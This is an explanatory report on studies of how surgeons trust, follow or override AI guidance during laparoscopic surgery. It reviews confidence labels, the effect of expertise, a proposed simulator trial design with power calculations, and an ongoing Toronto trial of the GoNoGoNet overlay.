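In the simulator, trainees with AI performed almost as well as experts without it. The trial included only four experts, so it is weak evidence of how experts as a group respond. On the injury video, certified surgeons did worse with the overlay than without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, since there were only 26 or 27 certified surgeons in each group. Still, it resembles a finding in Reverberi and colleagues' study of endoscopists, where experts were more vulnerable than others to wrong advice.

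Confidence labels may suit experienced surgeons better than beginners. In the study of trust, when the AI was at its best, senior clinicians had a median overlap of 0.95 with the enhanced display and 0.90 with the basic one (p = 0.066). Perhaps seniors are more inclined to redraw a good outline, but leave it alone when it is labelled reliable. However, the difference was not statistically significant, and it again reflects the labels and explanations together.

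Rank may also affect whether people feel free to disagree. One surgical resident in Mastrianni and colleagues' experiment said, "I may be more afraid to go against what the AI says". A senior surgeon found it "discomfiting" when the AI contradicted a decision, and distrusted it because nobody had explained how it was trained. Twelve of the 35 participants said they had ignored the recommendations altogether. A confidence score won't influence a surgeon who ignores the system, but a low one might give a reluctant resident a reason to disagree with it.

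### The decision that nobody has measured

Measuring surgeons' trust in AI is a poor substitute for recording what they do. In the pituitary study, the enhanced display lowered trust in bad outlines without significantly changing average performance. In Li and colleagues' first experiment, the stated confidence changed how often people adopted the AI's answer but hardly changed their trust. Surgeons' predictions about how they would use AI are even weaker evidence. In the survey by Badaloni and colleagues, 75.5% of surgeons said they would be confident relying on clinically validated AI during an operation, but most of them had never used any.

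None of these studies gave surgeons a hazard warning with a stated probability and counted how often they paused, checked or carried on. A simulator study could measure this. Every surgeon would receive the same warnings at the same moments, but only half would see a calibrated probability with each one. Researchers would then compare how often each group paused at true and false warnings.

Such a trial need not be very large. If surgeons pause at 60% of true warnings without a score, the trial would need about 82 true warnings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 80%. Responses from the same surgeon tend to be similar, so if each surgeon received four true warnings, each group might need about 132 warnings, and therefore 33 surgeons (assuming a correlation of 0.2 between one surgeon's responses).

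False warnings are the harder problem. If only one warning in twelve is true, as in the earlier example, each surgeon would have to receive 44 false warnings along with four true ones. Researchers would be tempted to leave out most of the false ones, but surgeons who found that half of the warnings were true would probably respond more readily than surgeons in a real operating room, and the trial would overestimate how well the system works.

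A trial in live operations is under way in Toronto. According to FindATrial's *AI to improve safety during laparoscopic gallbladder removal*, it will randomise 10 surgeons or fellows, with an estimated enrolment of 70. The surgeons see GoNoGoNet's green and red overlay, and a second model gives written feedback on the three CVS criteria, according to BiotechHunter's *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*. The trial began in September 2025 and was due to finish in July 2026, but the entry still lists it as recruiting.

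The displays in that description are colours and text, so the trial will not show how surgeons respond to a probability, but it could show something about how they override an AI. According to Syfrah, surgeons can ask the research coordinator to switch between the models or turn them off at any point. If the coordinator notes when they do so and what was on the screen, the trial will document surgeons rejecting AI guidance during real operations.
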